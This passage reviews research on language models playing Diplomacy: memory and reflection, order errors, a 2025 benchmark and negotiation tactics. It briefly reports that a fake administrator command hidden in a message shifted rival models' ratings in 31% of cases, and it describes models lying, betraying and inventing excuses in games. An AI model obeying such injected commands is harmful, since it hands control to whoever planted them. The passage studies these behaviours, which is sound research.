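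Diaries are also limited in Diplomacy because the game reveals players' orders but not the intentions behind them. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.1 repeatedly played Avalon, a hidden-role game, and wrote a reflection after each game with observations about every other player. All the secret roles had been revealed by then, so an agent could check which of its suspicions had been right. By contrast, a Diplomacy player's diary can record that Austria held instead of supporting the attack on Bulgaria, but not whether Austria had planned this all along or changed its mind after a letter from Turkey.

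### Friends and enemies on a five-point scale

Cicero's value function did not account for how warm its neighbors' messages had been. A relationship label such as "friendly" addresses this gap by carrying some of that information into the next turn, in a form that even a small model can use.

A one-word label also does not record whether a neighbor earned it by supporting an attack or by writing pleasant letters. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations with many agents, keeps similar records: a log of events, a reflective diary, and a label for each other agent. But it stores each label with a trust level and a history of recent interactions, and its agents can look up the underlying events. In Duffy and colleagues' scaffold, the reasons behind a label survive only if the model writes them in its diary.

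Labels can change without any change in behavior. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, all the other powers initially rated Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had a single negotiation phase to win them over. The researchers compared the ratings before any units moved. Lies improved ratings in 11% of cases, and a fake administrator's command hidden in a message did so in 31%. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the powers that Turkey was trying to persuade, so stronger models may resist such tricks better. Still, if a scaffold lets the model revise its ratings right after reading messages, a player could improve its rating through flattery alone, which would not be possible if ratings were based on a record of orders.

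The ratings also shift during the game. Most models rated all the other players as more hostile when they themselves gained centers, even though the others' opinions of them remained more neutral. This may be good judgment, since experienced players combine against a leader. The ratings may also reinforce themselves, because each label goes into the next prompt and can make the next message more hostile. Duffy and colleagues found that models wrote more aggressively when relations were worse, with a correlation as strong as −0.93 for one model. The correlation can't show whether bad relations caused the harsh messages or the reverse. Testing this would require hiding the labels from some players.

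### Richelieu: experience from self-play

Notes of this kind disappear when the game ends. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps what it has learned. The agent uses memory and reflection to plan strategy, reasons about the other players as it negotiates toward its goals, and adds experience to its memory through self-play. The underlying language model does not change. Cicero has a counterpart to each of these capabilities, based on trained networks and search.

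| Task | Cicero | Richelieu |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting rivals | Anchor policy learned from human games, adjusted by piKL | The language model reasons about the other players |
| Choosing a plan | Search over candidate orders, scored by a value function | The language model plans, using memory and reflection |
| Negotiating | Dialogue model trained on human messages, given an intent | The language model negotiates toward its goals |
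| Learning from self-play | Changes the networks' parameters | Adds experience to the memory |

The last row shows the main difference. After a practice game, Cicero's training changed a very large number of parameters by small amounts, and nobody can tell from them what the network learned from that game. Richelieu stores its experience and can draw on it in later games. A useful experience can affect the next game, while training usually needs many examples of the same thing. But stored experience helps only if the agent finds the right part at the right moment and applies it correctly.

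Self-play can also teach an agent habits that human players do not share, as happened with DORA. An agent that fills its memory by playing against copies of itself could learn, for example, that Austria always accepts a certain division of the Balkans. Training its language model on human writing may partly protect against this, since it should keep the agent's play and messages intelligible to people. But it constrains the agent much less than a penalty for departing from recorded human moves.

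### How stored lessons changed play in a Diplomacy variant

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) looks more closely at memory that lasts from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 played all seven states in a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with 27 centers and a limit of 20 rounds. After each game, every agent reviewed a summary and wrote down lessons. Each lesson had a situation, advice, and a confidence level of low, medium or high. Each agent kept its own memory, which grew over a campaign of about ten games.

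Before an agent chose its orders, the program added up to eight lessons to the prompt, with no more than two from any one game. It ranked them by

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × confidence

Relevance is the number of features two situations share, such as the size of the player's territory or the level of threat, divided by the number of distinct features across both. Suppose an agent has a small territory in the center of the map and faces a high threat. A lesson from the last game, about a small and threatened state on the coast, shares two of four features, so its relevance is 0.5. If its recency and confidence are both 1, it scores 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.75. An older lesson about exactly the same situation has a relevance of 1, but with a recency of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5 it scores 0.66. (The recency and confidence values are invented.) If the prompt has room for one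 more lesson, the program picks the newer, less relevant one.

The accumulated lessons seem to have changed how the agents played. The state of Chu can invade its neighbor Qin through a corridor that leads to two of Qin's three home centers, and it did so more often as a campaign went on. The correlation between a game's place in the campaign and a successful invasion was 0.68 in one campaign and 0.87 in a second. Memory was the only thing meant to carry over between games, so it is the most likely cause.

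That doesn't make the agents better players, because all seven were learning at once, and when Chu gained from an invasion, Qin had failed to learn to prevent it. Giving a memory to only one player could show whether stored lessons improve results, but Chan's campaigns always gave one to all seven.

In the main experiment, which concerned reflection, Chan gave one state, Han, an extra prompt before each set of orders. In some games Chan prompted Han to reflect generally, and in others to interpret a passage from the I-Ching, the Chinese book of divination, or a spread of Tarot cards. Han, the smallest and weakest state, did not win under any of these conditions. Its reasoning became longer with the I-Ching and the cards, but its results did not improve.

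Chan then tested the prompts without memory, on 40 fixed positions with eight repetitions of each prompt. The I-Ching and the Tarot cards made the model's reasoning about a third longer but did not clearly change how often its units held their positions. The control prompt also asked for reflection, so the experiment does not show what the model would do without being asked to reflect.

When Han used the I-Ching only to reflect after each game, or only before giving orders, 50% to 60% of the games ended in a stalemate in which no centers changed hands for three rounds. None did when Han used it for both. Each of these conditions was tested in one campaign of ten games. Lessons carried over from each game to the next, so an accident in the first could affect the other nine, and the ten games are closer to one observation than to ten. Even among campaigns run under the same condition, the share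 of games in which Chu broke into Qin's home centers ranged from 40% to 100%.

A longer memory may make alliances harder. Chan summarizes an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), who had seven models play four social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others' cooperation. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models received more of their past interactions. A Diplomacy player needs to remember betrayals, but if it gives them too much weight, it may turn down an alliance it needs.

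### What memory does in other tasks

Outside Diplomacy, the case for memory looks stronger. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) collects several experiments in which researchers removed agents' memory. In a simulation of everyday life, agents that could no longer reflect on their experiences stopped planning over several days and were giving repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours. On a set of tasks that build on one another over several sessions, the completion rate fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent with an active memory was replaced by one that had only a long prompt. The survey concludes that memory often matters more than which language model an agent uses.

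In Diplomacy, unlike in most of these tasks, old information can become wrong. A note that Austria is an ally may be false by the time the Italian player reads it, whereas the solution to an earlier part of a task usually remains valid. Diplomacy prompts are also long even before memories are added. For both reasons, the gains may not be the same size in Diplomacy.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports a result similar to the order-history one, on a benchmark that includes airline tasks. A separate agent kept notes on the work so far and decided when to remind the acting model of something. Showing the model all the notes at every step was better than giving it no memory, but scored 2.8 points lower on average than selective reminders. For Diplomacy, this suggests that a scaffold should remind the model of the broken promise about Bulgaria when Austria next offers support, but not while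 Italy is negotiating with France about Piedmont.

Past experience also works best when combined with analysis of the current position. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent in another strategy game. The agent retrieved past episodes and explored options based on its current situation. It did worse against the game's built-in opponents when it relied on the retrieved episodes alone.

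### Does learning through memory count as prompting?

Richelieu is a borderline case of a prompted player. Although its general-purpose language model has no extra training on Diplomacy, the agent has practiced the game. Duffy and colleagues count it among the systems that need some form of game-specific training, and contrast it with their own scaffold.

Their view is reasonable if the question is what a general model can do in its first game. Richelieu's results depend on the model's general knowledge and on its memory of earlier games, which gives it an advantage over an agent that starts with an empty memory. The method still differs from fine-tuning in practical ways. Developers can read the stored experience if it is in text, delete bad lessons, and in principle transfer the rest to a newer model. They can also remove everything the agent has learned by emptying the memory, whereas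 undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old network.

The distinction is also less sharp for Duffy and colleagues' basic prompts, which took months of testing with different models and already contain advice from people who know the game, such as to expand aggressively and avoid holding. A model that follows this advice has not worked it out from general knowledge. But people wrote these lessons, while in the other case the agent collected its own.

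Richelieu is best described as a trained agent built on a model with no Diplomacy training. Its results can show how much practice improves a fixed language model's play, but should not be taken as evidence of what instructions alone achieve. Researchers could separate the effects of practice and instructions by running the same model with an empty memory and with a full one, against opponents that had no part in the practice games.

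## Order errors and tactical skill of prompted models

Whatever a prompted player remembers, plans or promises, it changes the board only through its orders. Those orders can go wrong in three ways:

- An invalid order breaks the rules, and the game engine rejects it. For example, the Italian player writes an order for a fleet that it lost last year.
- A valid order can fail. Italy orders Greece to Bulgaria, Austria holds instead of supporting the attack, and the Italian army bounces.
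- A valid order can succeed and still waste the turn. A French army in Gascony holds, although Spain, next door, has a supply center that nobody owns or defends.

Software can catch invalid orders by checking them against the rules. A player has to predict its rivals and coordinate its own orders to avoid failed orders, and it needs a plan to avoid wasted turns. The share of orders that succeed is a poor measure of skill because a player that held with every unit would rarely fail, while a strong player sometimes keeps an enemy out of a region by ordering a move that it expects to bounce.

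### Legal moves and good moves

Specialized agents rule out invalid orders by design. Cicero's planner chooses among legal sets of orders and works out their results under the rules. DipNet, the network introduced in *No Press Diplomacy*, writes a player's orders one unit at a time, and the program removes invalid orders from its choices at each step. With this restriction, even an untrained network predicted human orders better than a random model did.

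A scaffold could restrict a prompted model in the same way, but *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) suggests that this would not be enough for a weak model. The study tested two small language models on a new strategy game. When they answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and they won no games. When the program let them choose only legal moves, they still lost every game to a simple rule-based player and most games to one that moved at random.

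Legal orders can also conflict with each other. In another strategy game, described in *RuleSmith* (2026), agents running on an 8-billion-parameter model attempted 33,834 actions, and 3.3% of them failed at execution, mostly because of conflicts with other actions in the same turn. The same thing happens in Diplomacy when a player orders two armies into one region and they bounce off each other. The order prompt used by Duffy and colleagues tells the model to avoid this by giving exactly one move order for a region it wants to take and using its other units for support.

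### The 2025 benchmark

The most detailed measurements of prompted players come from Duffy and colleagues' 2025 benchmark. Each tested model played France in 20 full-press games, which had three rounds of negotiation per turn and ended no later than the game year 1925. Devstral-Small played the other six countries. The tested models used basic prompts rather than the improved ones the researchers also developed.

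The score is the sum of years survived, centers and a bonus for an early solo victory. Judging from the published scores, years count from 1900. If France reaches the end of 1925 with 14 centers, it scores 25 + 14 = 39. If it wins in 1920, five years early, with 18 centers, it scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. If another player eliminates it in 1912, it scores 12.

| Model | Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
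|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
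| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The scale makes the models look closer than they were, because France gets 25 points just for surviving. Without those points, o3 scores 16.2 and Gemma 3 12B scores 4.4. These would be their average numbers of centers if every game had lasted until 1925 without an early win. An equal share of the board is just under five centers, so Gemma kept about an equal share against the six copies of Devstral-Small, while o3 came close to the 18 needed for a solo victory.

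The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals, since they match the p-value that Duffy and colleagues report for the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2. The intervals of the top six models overlap, so the benchmark doesn't establish an order among them, but it does separate them from the bottom five. The Arena rating predicts these scores only roughly, with a correlation of 0.65. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest rating in the table but did about as well as o4-mini. Qwen3-235B scored almost four points lower than o4-mini, although their ratings are nearly the same.

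### How often the orders were invalid

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, depending on the model. If a player has ten units and each order has the same independent chance of being invalid, all ten orders would be valid on 54% of turns at a 6% error rate and on 22% of turns at a 14% error rate.

The harm an error does depends on the order. An invalid order becomes a hold if retrying fails, which may do no harm if the unit had little to do. But if the order was meant to support an attack, the attack may fail too, wasting both units' turns. Duffy and colleagues found that models rarely used support orders and that those they did use were often invalid. The models had to work out support for other players' units themselves and get the notation right. An order sending a fleet to Spain, Bulgaria or St. Petersburg, for example, has to name one of the territory's two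 coasts.

Most models gave more invalid orders per turn as they gained units. Some of that increase is expected because more units require more orders. At a constant 10% error rate, a player would make 0.4 errors per turn with four units and 1.2 with twelve. But errors per turn hardly rose for o3 and o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power on each answer, so their error rate per order must have fallen as they gained units.

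Most move orders succeeded, and most failures were bounces. Only about half of the orders to support a move worked. In the other cases, an enemy cut the support or dislodged the supporting unit, or the order was legal but had no effect. Stronger models did better with both kinds of order. They also used supports and convoys more often, whereas many smaller models ordered more than half of their units to hold.

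### Telling the models to attack

Duffy and colleagues suspected that the models held so often because their training data contained little writing about Diplomacy strategy. The standard prompt already told the models to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, so the researchers wrote three increasingly forceful versions. Mistral-Small responded as follows.

| Prompt | Main change | Orders that were holds |
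|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first and allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Most holds waste a turn, and even failed moves keep enemies busy | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Holding never wins; name the centers you will capture | 24.1% |

A drop in holds shows only that the model followed instructions. Complete games give better evidence that the instructions improved its play. With the third prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten with the baseline prompt, and captured nearly twice as many centers. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but a difference in wins this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

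Moves also succeeded more often with each version, although a player that attacks more might be expected to bounce more. Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often with the third prompt. Even so, only about 10% of its orders were supports or convoys, while 66.1% were moves and 24.1% were holds. Since a lone unit cannot dislodge a lone defender, a player that gives so few supports must make most of its gains in undefended provinces.

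*To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy's own August 2025 account in Every, reports that GPT-5 was easy to beat with basic prompts but became a strong contender with an aggressive one. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model without special prompting. A ranking based on basic prompts, like the one in the table of scores, therefore partly reflects how aggressively each model plays by default, and a low-ranked model might play well if prompted to attack.

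The third prompt is also bad advice in some positions, because a unit ordered to move cannot receive support to hold. If Russia and Turkey are both about to attack Budapest, the Austrian player does better to hold there with support from a neighboring unit than to move the army elsewhere. A player rarely loses an exposed center to an opponent as passive as an uncoached small model, but people would notice the opening sooner.

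### Testing a prompt on one turn

Complete games are an expensive way to compare prompts. Two games that differ by one order in 1903 may have nothing in common by 1910, so a researcher needs many games to distinguish a prompt's effect from luck. A set of 20 benchmark games cost from $15 with Mistral-Small to $250 with o3.

A much cheaper method, which Duffy and colleagues call Critical State Analysis, is to replay a single turn many times. Every replay starts from the same board, so the differences come only from the prompt and the models' random choice of words, which averages out over many repetitions. An experiment with 120 replays cost less than $10.

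The researchers found three changes that helped Devstral-Small.

First, they added a short list of possible moves to the prompt. The longer descriptions of each unit already included these moves, so the list contained no new information. It probably helped because the model no longer had to find the moves in a long text.

They also explained what support orders are for and gave 12 examples. This raised the success rate of orders overall but hardly changed that of support orders. Most of the gain was in moves. The model may have learned to combine its units better, since a well-placed support shows up in the count as a successful move. The measurements don't separate this from a general improvement in how the model wrote its orders.

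Finally, they removed the order history. An order that was right in the spring is often wrong in the fall, when the unit is in a different region. Combining all three changes worked best.

The method is good at finding mistakes that a model makes repeatedly, but a prompt that leads the model to make safe moves into empty regions would raise the success rate without improving the model's position. A change that helps on one board may not help on another. Complete games are still needed to confirm that a higher success rate leads to better results.

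### Does talking hold a player back?

In the benchmark, other players rated o3 favorably even when it had a large army, which usually makes a player unpopular. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations held o3 back, and its lead over Kimi-K2 did grow from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 points (p = 0.021) when they removed messages.

This result fits their explanation, but the evidence that the gap really changed between the two kinds of game is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The gap changed by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 calculated from the p-values. A change at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

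The change could also have come from Kimi-K2, which often threatened its neighbors and would lose any concessions it won that way when nobody could send messages. Prompts are also shorter without conversations, and the two models may not benefit equally from that. A more direct test would count how often o3 left an undefended center alone because it belonged to a player it rated as a friend, and check whether o3 took such centers when it could not talk.

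### Newer models

General-purpose models, or at least the scaffolds around them, improved quickly at the basics. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal, single-player version of Diplomacy. Later that year, models with 24 billion parameters were finishing complete seven-player games in Duffy and colleagues' scaffold. The tests differ too much to separate the effect of better models from that of a better description of the board.

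Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2025 benchmark, so its scores and error rates apply to an earlier generation. No study appears to have reported an invalid-order rate in Diplomacy for a model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who tested how well GPT-6 models predict a turn's result from every player's orders. This skill can help a model avoid orders that fail, but the test does not measure whether the model's own orders are valid.

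The researchers compared the models with a simple program that assumes every order succeeds. Across all types of turn, the program predicted the next board exactly in 51.1% of cases and GPT-6-Sol in 40.5%. GPT-6-Sol was more accurate than the program on movement turns, where orders conflict (10.1% against 4.8%), but less accurate on retreats and winter adjustments, which are mostly bookkeeping (71.4% against 98.2%).

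When GPT-6-Sol also saw the previous three turns, its accuracy rose to 53.3% overall and 18.8% on movement turns. The smaller GPT-6-Luna did slightly worse with the history, and Devstral-Small, on a different task, had also written better orders without it. A stronger model may be able to learn from past turns how orders interact, while a weaker one copies them.

Ni and colleagues also replaced one player's orders and had the models predict the new board. Sometimes the replacement made no difference. For example, an unsupported Italian attack from Greece on a defended Bulgaria leaves the same board as a hold. In such cases, GPT-6-Sol predicted a change 83.3% of the time, even though it was given everyone else's orders. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B made this mistake 29.4% of the time. A player with this weakness may choose one order over another for a benefit that doesn't exist. But GPT-6-Sol ran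 at low reasoning effort and without a map, so it could probably do better in a good scaffold.

Studies of other games also found that recent models still break rules when they must track the board themselves. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, although it reasoned about five times as long as in familiar ones. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game with a partly hidden map, the engine rejected 5.6% of 5,258 actions. About a third of the rejected actions involved a place the player could not see, which cannot happen in Diplomacy. Another 19% involved units that didn't exist or belonged to someone else, a mistake a Diplomacy player can easily make. A list of legal orders should prevent many such errors, so neither rate is a good estimate for a 2026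 model in Diplomacy.

### France against six copies of a weak model

Even accurate scores from the 2025 benchmark would not show how well a model plays Diplomacy in general, because the model plays France, one of the easier countries. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with Cicero, people did far better as France than as Austria or Turkey. A model that expands well as France, on the western edge of the map, may not defend Austria well, since Austria has neighbors on every side from the start.

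The opponents were also weak, and all six were copies of Devstral-Small, so a player that discovers how to exploit one can exploit the rest. Meta's BRBot, which trained against a single imitation policy, showed the risk of judging a program against identical opponents. The benchmark also gave a prompted France until 1925 to wear its opponents down, while Cicero's league games stopped after 1908.

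The specialized agents have faced harder tests. Diplodocus played 100 no-press games against people, and Dharna and colleagues quote an assessment that it "really pushed the skill ceiling" of that form of the game. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark includes no human players, and they list the single country and the narrow range of opponents among its limitations.

Every's 2025 tournament among 18 models had stronger opponents. Seven models played in each game, and each could send up to five messages before writing its orders. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* reports that the organizers ran dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours, and that the most successful models deceived and betrayed the others, while Claude models often pursued peace rather than victory. But the tournament was partly a show for a live audience, and its results depend on both negotiation and tactics, so they don't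 establish which model wrote the best orders.

A game from Duffy and colleagues' study shows how much the opponent can matter. Kimi-K2, which ranked second in the benchmark, played Turkey, and o3 played neighboring Russia. In the fall of 1903, Turkey could still defend itself, but o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centers, in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed. Russia took Constantinople, then moved on Ankara, another home center, and had captured Turkey's last home center by the fall of 1905. Good relations did not stop o3 from attacking. The researchers chose this game because it was striking, so it can't show how often Kimi-K2 gave in. Turkey would have lost even if every order that gave up Constantinople was valid and successful.

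## Negotiating skill compared with Cicero and with people

Negotiating skill, in the sense that matters for results, is the ability to change what other players do to one's own advantage. For example, o3 gained a supply center by demanding Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, which Kimi-K2 accepted. This skill differs from fluency and from a human-like style, because a program could write well and greet, joke and apologize as often as people do without persuading anyone to change their orders.

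Orders alone rarely reveal negotiating skill. Li and colleagues describe a human game in which Turkey, after betraying Russia, proposed a new alliance. Turkey suggested that Russia attack Moscow or Warsaw and use its army in Budapest to support a move from Rumania to Serbia. Russia followed both suggestions, and Turkey supported the attack on Moscow. The researchers present this as successful persuasion, but Russia may have planned to attack Moscow anyway, since it asked Turkey for support there on the same turn. To help distinguish persuasion from existing plans, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation.

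### What Cicero learned from human messages

Cicero's dialogue model learned from almost 13 million messages what Diplomacy players usually write and when. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, gives an example in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. When Cicero planned a move that a neighbor would dislike, its filters sometimes rejected every honest message, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it would often open with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time." Zijlstra presumes that the model picked this up from people, who often say it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't keep using it on the same player. The neighbor would often forgive the move and keep cooperating, and Cicero kept what it had gained.

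A prompted model could easily write the same sentence, but it lacks Cicero's training on thousands of games in which players said such things to one another and then gave orders. That training, however, rewarded Cicero's dialogue model for predicting human messages, whether or not they had persuaded anyone. This may be one reason Cicero persuaded people only about half as often as other people did.

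A general-purpose model has the opposite strengths to Cicero. Cicero's planner can choose which orders a message is about but cannot make the dialogue model apologize or appeal to fairness, whereas a prompted model can immediately follow an instruction to do so. It can also discuss conditions and other players' motives. *SPIN-Bench* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 1,864 Diplomacy messages written by language models. DeepSeek-R1 used conditional plans most often, such as offering support only if the other player moves first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku referred most often to other players' intentions.

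These abilities did not reliably help. *SPIN-Bench* found that allowing negotiation often had counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as o1. DeepSeek-R1's performance did not decline significantly, which the study attributes to the model's tendency to propose one-sided deals and provoke conflict. Most of the models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators.

### Eight tactics in human games

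Li and colleagues studied 4,000 games from webDiplomacy to find out which kinds of talk are associated with success among people. The site's administrator had selected games with several experienced players and no missed turns. A language model, Qwen3-8B, then identified which of eight tactics, if any, each message used.

To check the labels, three of the researchers labeled 128 messages from a different set of human games by hand. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.678, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with them moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers did. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognize, but personal thoughts were difficult.

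They then compared each player's use of the tactics with the number of centers the player gained or lost over the year. The last column of the table comes from a regression that also accounts for how much the player wrote. Its coefficients are on a different scale from the correlations, so only their signs and relative sizes matter here.

| Tactic | Content of the message | Correlation with yearly center gain | Coefficient, adjusted for message volume |
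|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans or goals for particular moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Building trust between the two players | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | News about a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Justifying or speculating about moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliments | Praise for the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Encouragement about the recipient's position | 0.15 | −0.25 |
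| Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centers. Talk of concrete moves had the strongest correlation, but it was still a modest 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in yearly gains. Programs that used the tactics to predict players' success were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. Personal thoughts may have the lowest correlation partly because their labels were the least reliable.

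People who write more use more of every tactic, which explains why the results change after the adjustment. Only rapport and talk of moves keep a clear positive link with gains, and the coefficients for four tactics become negative. Li and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their conclusion that appeals to logic and credibility work best and that players are skeptical of emotional appeals. Rapport, which they class as an emotional tactic, has the second-highest coefficient, and reasoning, their only logical tactic, has a negative one.

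The researchers also compared the winner of each game with one randomly chosen loser. Because players with more centers have more units to discuss, the researchers compared winners and losers at the same center count. With five centers, winners used about 20 tactics per year and losers about 12.5. With six, the figures were about 18 and 11. The differences were statistically significant from four to eight centers. With three centers, losers used more tactics than winners, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

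### Other explanations for the link

None of this shows that talking causes success, because a favorable position can give players both more to discuss and centers to gain. Suppose France and Germany are dividing up a collapsing England. They have a lot to discuss, and each gains a center that year, but they might have taken those centers even if they had barely talked.

Skill and effort could have a similar effect. A player who cares about the game may answer every letter and also spend longer on the orders. Comparing players with equal numbers of centers does not rule out this explanation. It also does not distinguish a player with friendly neighbors from one with three attackers. Mowshowitz observed that people become curt with players they are about to attack, so the player with three attackers may have few conversations to take part in.

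Apologies could even result from success. A player who betrays a neighbor in the spring may apologize before the fall turn, after which the captured center counts as a gain for the year. The data would show the apology and the gain together, although the attack came first.

The results are still useful as a description of how successful human players talk. They also fit the rules, since a player can't support a move effectively without knowing exactly what it is. But advice to write more about moves would go beyond the evidence, because nobody varied what the players wrote while keeping everything else the same.

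### Small models in human conversations

Li and colleagues next compared people with three language models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), a version of it trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Magistral (24 billion parameters). For each of 1,000 negotiation phases from human games, they gave a model the conversation, the previous orders and the positions of all units and centers, and had it write one reply in place of a human player.

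Magistral's mix of tactics was the closest to people's, and the mix used by the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was the furthest. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did, and they rarely hedged or joked. One human player wrote of England, "as long as they die, I'm content," while the models tended to make formal promises of continued partnership.

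Part of the measured gap may come from message length. The researchers recorded whether each tactic was present and divided by the number of sentences. A person who proposes a move in a single sentence scores 1 for that tactic, while a model that makes the same proposal in a four-sentence reply scores 0.25. The researchers also used a second measure, which reduces this problem by comparing only the proportions of the tactics.

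The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human dialogue turns from phases in which players had gained supply centers. Cicero's dialogue model had trained on about 700 times as many messages. The fine-tuned models negotiated somewhat more like people, especially in their use of rapport, compliments and apologies. The difference between their mix of tactics and people's shrank by 2.2% for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and by 0.7% for Magistral.

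The change in vocabulary was less consistent. The researchers counted words associated with emotion, logic and credibility in each model's replies, which gives nine comparisons. Word use moved significantly closer to human usage in four of them, moved away from it in three, and hardly changed in two. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning already used words associated with credibility at about twice the human rate, and fine-tuning raised that rate slightly.

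A model can use a more human mix of tactics and still make bad proposals. After fine-tuning, one model offered to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St. Petersburg. Both moves are impossible because neither pair of regions is adjacent, and the army cannot be convoyed to Moscow, which is inland. A human ally would see at once that the offer was worthless, but Li and colleagues cite the model's plans for Moscow and St. Petersburg as an example of more explicit commitments.

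Choosing training examples from successful phases does not solve this problem, since a player may gain a center through good orders after a pointless conversation. The experiment also stopped after one reply, so no one chose orders in response to it, and the researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned models won more often. The experiment shows that training on human messages can change a small model's style, but it does not show how a large 2026 model would compare.

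Tone is also a poor predictor of results in complete games. Duffy and colleagues rated how aggressively four models wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small both stayed mild, yet Gemini scored more than eight points higher on the benchmark. Kimi-K2 was much more aggressive than Gemini but had about the same benchmark score. It became more restrained against stronger models, which suggests that it adjusted its approach to its opponents.

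### One power against six enemies

A better way to study persuasion is to keep the position fixed and change only the message. Duffy and colleagues did this in their experiment with Turkey and its six enemies, set in the spring of 1920. They told the model playing Turkey which approach to take to improve its ratings, and ran 20 trials for each approach. They repeated the experiment with three models as Turkey: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

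Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning, appeals to empathy or appeals to fairness. The success rates of the last three could not be clearly distinguished from zero. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1 mini had little success with any of these approaches. In another condition, an injected command shifted ratings more than ordinary persuasion did. This is evidence of a security weakness in the recipient, not of negotiating skill in the sender.

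The differences between the approaches are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations from human games, because the researchers chose which approach Turkey tried. However, they counted any improvement as a success, even from "enemy" to "unfriendly," and they stopped before anyone gave orders. A neighbor might accept Turkey's apology and then attack Ankara as planned, which would not count as persuasion under the definition used by Wongkamjan and colleagues.

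The ranking of approaches may also reflect the weaknesses of Mistral-Small, which played all six recipients. Zijlstra's account suggests that apologies can also work on people, but his example was a plausible excuse made during a working relationship. People who had fought Turkey for twenty game years might be harder to win over.

### People against prompted models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well prompted models negotiate with people in Diplomacy. Cicero was tested in games with people, so its results are still more relevant to this question. Experiments have mostly shown that prompted models can influence one another, and a tactic that works on a cooperative chatbot may fail on an experienced human player.

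Researchers have begun such tests in other negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with prompted agents. Participants could win prizes for good results, and they answered questions about the experience after each negotiation. Measuring both the results and the experience would be useful in Diplomacy, where a player who gets a good deal but leaves the other side resentful may suffer for it a game year later. The researchers were still collecting data because they estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations per agent.

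A direct comparison in Diplomacy could reuse the persuasion measure of Wongkamjan and colleagues, with people playing some seats and prompted models playing the others. Researchers would also need to check whether a changed order helped the player who suggested it, since a player can persuade a neighbor to make a move that brings the persuader no advantage.

Such a test should use current models, which may negotiate much better than those of 2025. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had recent models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower against one another. In this game, a secret team tries to avoid exposure while the other players share information and vote on whom to execute. Patel reports that models on the secret team carried out inventive schemes together and bluffed on the spot, and that their opponents sometimes reasoned together to expose them. The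 models were still limited in long-term planning. That weakness could matter more in Diplomacy, where players have no fixed teams and a useful ally in 1902 may be the main obstacle to winning in 1907.

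## Honesty about intentions in trained and prompted players

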